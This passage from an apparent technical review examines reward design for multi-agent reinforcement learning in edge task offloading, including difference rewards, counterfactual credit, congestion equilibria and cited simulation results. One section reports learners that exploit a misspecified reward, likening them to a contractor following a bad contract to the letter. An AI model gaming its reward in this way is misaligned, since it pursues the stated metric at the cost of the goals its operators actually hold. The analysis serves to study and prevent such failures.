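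VCG's baseline is how well the others could do if they rearranged themselves without the agent, while Wolpert and colleagues keep the others' actions fixed. If one of the five offloaders had computed locally, the total would have been 76 with the others' actions fixed, but 75 if another device had taken its place. The offloader's reward is therefore 1 under the fixed-action baseline and 0 under the VCG baseline. Under either baseline, offloading earns 1 more than computing locally.

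The difference reward also doesn't depend on agents reporting honestly. A VCG operator calculates welfare from what agents say their tasks are worth, whereas a fleet owner can measure its own devices' delays and battery use. The owner still has to decide how to weigh delay against battery use, and to estimate what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

### How much faster agents learn

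Wolpert and colleagues tested the reward on a crowding problem in which 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar each week. The nights correspond to servers. A night's value to the group rose until six agents attended and then fell, so there were four times as many agents as the bar could serve well. Each agent learned only from its own past rewards.

| Reward for each agent | Outcome | A typical result after 2,000 weeks |
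|---|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | poor, and worse over time | 3.25 |
| The value of the whole week (common reward) | reached the optimum after 6,500 weeks | 6.01 |
| The difference reward | reached the optimum more than 30 times faster | 13.05 |

In a simpler version, where only one night had any value, agents with the common reward needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long as those with the difference reward. The common reward also did worse as the number of agents grew, while the difference reward was hardly affected. An agent could calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night, but calculating the common reward required the attendance on all seven nights.

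In the best outcome, six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 all went on the seventh, which made it worthless. This maximises the total, as the designers asked, but a company would not want to treat 132 paying customers this way.

### Estimating what would have happened

In the bar and ten-device examples, a simple formula gives the system's result. With real queues and random arrivals, a designer has to simulate the alternative or learn to predict it.

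Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, compared the two methods using eight simulated firefighting agents that had to limit the spread of a fire. The simulator could return to any moment and replay a step without one agent's action, while keeping all random events the same. When the random events were not kept the same, the estimates of an agent's contribution varied 934 times as much.

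| Reward during training | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Common reward | 26.6% |
| Reward for treating cells on or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replays | 20.9% |
| Credit estimated by a learned critic | 27.0% |

The critic was a network that predicted the team's result for each action an agent could take, and gave the agent credit for doing better than its average action. Critics of this kind predicted the team's results well, but the credit they assigned was 9 to 42 times too large. An agent's contribution is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either can be larger than the contribution itself. An offloading study therefore can't show that its devices get the right credit just by reporting an accurate critic.

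An exact difference reward can also mislead. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, a 2026 paper on language models, removes one agent from a team and compares the joint results. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports slightly worse results with such a reward than with a common one. One agent in that system combined the findings of several others, and removing a finding put it in a situation it had not trained for, so the difference also measured how well it handled the gap. This should matter less in offloading, because computing locally is an ordinary choice that the other devices encounter all the time.

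### Agents that are stuck together

Even an exactly calculated difference reward can leave agents in a poor equilibrium. Suppose phone A's task takes 1 second on server P and 3 on server Q, while phone B's takes 3 seconds on P and 1 on Q. If both use the same server, each task takes twice as long as it would alone.

| A's server | B's server | A's time | B's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | P | 3 | 3 | 6 |
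| P | P | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| P | Q | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Starting from the first row, neither phone moves under the difference reward, because moving alone raises the total delay from 6 to 8. If each phone minimised only its own delay, A would move to P, B would then move to Q, and they would reach the best outcome.

*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* measures this risk for users who share several resources, each with a cost that rises linearly with the number of users. Charging each user their full marginal effect gives the same incentives as a difference reward. With this charge, the total cost at the worst equilibrium is up to 3 times the optimum, compared with 2.5 times without a charge. Charges designed to limit the worst case, using only each resource's own cost function, reduce the ratio to about 2.01.

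These worst cases may be fragile. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that when an equilibrium is as bad as the theory allows, every agent is indifferent between its current choice and its choice in the optimum. A little random exploration might be enough to move the agents out of such an equilibrium. However, the proof assumes that all agents using a resource bear the same cost. Phones A and B bear different costs, and each would clearly lose by moving first, so a trainer would have to let them explore moves together.

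### Devices that agree on how often to offload

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (Fox, De Pellegrini and Altman, 2025) presents a method that needs little communication. At each step, a device waits, processes its data locally or offloads. Its reward combines its own cost, which rises as its data gets older or its battery runs out, with a penalty *d*(*n*) if it offloads, where *n* is the total number of devices offloading.

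That penalty is only the congestion the device itself suffers, so it would not stop a sixth device from joining the server in the ten-device example. The coordination comes from a limit θ on how often each device may offload. Training has three levels:

1. With the limits fixed, each device learns its best behaviour on its own. It assumes that the others offload as often as their limits allow, so it uses *d*(1 + the sum of the others' limits) as the penalty.
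2. If a device offloads more often than its limit allows, its training program raises an extra internal charge for offloading. If it offloads less, the charge falls.
3. Now and then, the devices update the limits together to reduce the total cost.

The third step accounts for the harm to others. Suppose ten devices each have a limit of 0.2 and the penalty is *n* − 1. Raising one device's limit by 0.1 adds 0.1 to each other device's penalty whenever it offloads. The other nine each offload a fifth of the time, so together they lose 0.18 per step. The limit should rise only if the device saves more than this.

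The devices occasionally share the limits and the few numbers needed to update them. They don't exchange their data, battery levels or individual actions.

Replacing the actual number of offloaders with the expected number causes no error if the penalty is linear. For other penalties, Fox and colleagues give an upper bound on the error, but it can be very loose. With the same ten devices and a penalty of (*n* − 1)², using the expected number gives a total penalty of 6.5 per step. The true average is 9.4 if the devices decide independently, so the error is 2.9, while the bound is 25.9. Even so, the approximation underestimates the penalty for crowding by almost a third.

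Fox and colleagues also prove that the limits converge to a local optimum, where no small change would lower the total cost. The proof assumes that each device finds its best behaviour between updates.

They tested the method in small artificial systems of up to 50 devices, with 15 runs per setting.

| Compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| Devices that learn independently | The new method did better at every size; in larger systems, even never offloading beat independent learning |
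| MAPPO, which trains separate devices with a central critic | Competitive in small systems, much worse in larger ones with the same amount of training |
| One central program that controls every device | Reasonable with 10 devices, very poor with 20 |

The independent learners offloaded too often, as the ten-device example would predict. Giving them a common reward helped little, which Fox and colleagues attribute to the noisier signal. With 10 devices, MAPPO caught up after about six times as much training, so the advantage there is faster training rather than a better final result. The central program was also at a disadvantage, because it had to learn which actions were impossible by receiving large penalties for them.

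The model has no queue that carries over from one step to the next. Congestion at the server slows only the devices that offload in that step, so the tests provide little evidence about a server that takes minutes to clear a backlog.

### Adding a team score to each device's own

Rafid, Famitafreshi and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Offloading*, use more central information during training and none of it afterwards. Each device chooses an edge server and what fraction of its task to send there. If it meets its deadlines and stays within its energy budget, its reward is

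1/(its own average cost) + λ/(the average cost of all devices).

If it doesn't, a penalty replaces the first term. During training, a central critic uses information about the whole system to evaluate the devices' actions. Once deployed, each device decides from its own observations, without messages from other devices.

The team term resembles DRACO's shared utilisation term, since every device receives the same amount. It therefore doesn't solve credit assignment. Unlike a difference reward, it also needs tuning, because it changes behaviour only if λ is large enough. In the ten-device example, the sixth device gains 0.067 on the first term by offloading, while the average cost rises only from 7.5 to 7.6. The team term stops it from offloading only if λ is above 38. With λ at 1, nine devices offload, as they would under free choice.

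| Method in simulation | Average cost | Tasks finished on time |
|---|---|---|
| Rafid and colleagues' design | 0.35 | nearly 100% |
| MADDPG, another method with central training | between 0.35 and 1.25 | 82% |
| Multi-agent Q-learning with fixed offloading levels | 1.25 | 72% |
| Always offload everything | 2.4–2.7 | 50–55% |
| Always compute locally | 3.75 | 16–18% |

These results don't show what the team term contributes, because no baseline differs from the design only in that term. The cost column also counts only episodes without violations, so the costs of different methods come from different sets of episodes.

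The printed settings can't have produced the last column either. The smallest task has 0.8 megabytes of input and needs 1,000 cycles per bit, or 6.4 billion cycles in total. The fastest device would take 6.4 seconds, but the longest deadline is 1 second, so local computing should never succeed. The deadlines would be more plausible if the task sizes were in megabits, but it would still be uncertain how large the improvement is.

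### A reward does what it says

A single owner avoids dishonest reports but can still set the wrong goal. Golla, Korine Palli and Bandaru (2026), in *SLA-Aware Task Offloading in the IoT Edge-Cloud Continuum*, measured the resulting harm in four systems small enough to calculate the best possible behaviour exactly. In the simplest, the operator's penalty is 10 for a late critical task and 2 for a late analytics task. One reward deducted 6 for either.

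| Behaviour of a perfect learner | Late critical tasks | Late analytics tasks | All late tasks | Operator's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the equal penalty | 10.2% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.51 |
| Trained on the operator's real costs | 2.1% | 15.8% | 8.9% | 0.26 |

The learner with the equal penalty acted in line with its reward and had fewer late tasks, but it cost the operator almost twice as much. Across the four systems, a perfect learner's cost under the equal penalty was 65% to 118% above the lowest possible. Better training can't fix this, and neither can a difference reward, which only divides credit for the goal the designer chose.

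Smaller mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose the reward correctly deducts 10 for a late critical task and 2 for a late analytics task, but also adds 1 for each task on time. Being late then lowers the reward by 11 or 3 compared with being on time, so a critical task counts 3.7 times as much as an analytics task instead of 5 times. In one system, this raised the cost by 10.4%. Golla and colleagues correct it by choosing penalties so that the penalty plus the bonus is proportional to the real cost. This brought a perfect learner within 0.13% of the optimum in every system.

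Learning in practice added further losses. With suitable rewards, trained agents came within 9 to 11% of the optimum in the smallest system but stayed 41 to 76% above it in the larger ones, where a simple rule tuned for each system beat the agents' average. Ten times as much training didn't close the gap.

Garrido-Merchán compares an agent that exploits a flawed reward to a contractor who follows a badly written contract to the letter. The owner's task is still a kind of mechanism design, but the main difficulty is now stating the goal correctly rather than getting honest reports.

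### Who can retrain the devices

Training doesn't stop separate owners from changing how their devices behave. If five of the ten devices offload, as the difference reward intends, the owner of a sixth can retrain that device on its own cost alone, and it will then offload too. Owners could likewise loosen their devices' limits in the design by Fox and colleagues, who prove that loosening a device's limit never makes that device worse off but harms the others whenever they offload. Without payments or some way to enforce the limits, each owner would want a loose limit for itself and strict ones for everyone else.

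Central training also requires owners to share data. A critic that sees the whole system may receive each device's task sizes, battery level and connection quality, which rival companies might not want to reveal. Fox and colleagues' method exposes much less, although a device's limit still shows roughly how often it needs the server.

Neither objection applies to the many fleets that have one owner, such as a warehouse's robots, a factory's sensors or a mobile operator's base stations. If one operator owned all the base stations that Chen, Zhou and Xu studied, it could minimise their joint cost without working out what each station should pay the others.

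The result then depends on which devices share the reward. Suppose one company owns five of the ten devices and trains them to minimise the company's total cost, while the other five have separate owners. All five outsiders offload, and the company does best by offloading two or three of its own devices, for a cost of 44 either way. The total for all ten is then 79 or 84, which is better than the 91 or 100 under free choice but still above the minimum of 75. The outsiders also get most of the benefit, since each has a cost of 7 or 8, while the company's devices average 8.8. The company has no reason to keep more of its devices off the server to help the outsiders unless someone pays it to.
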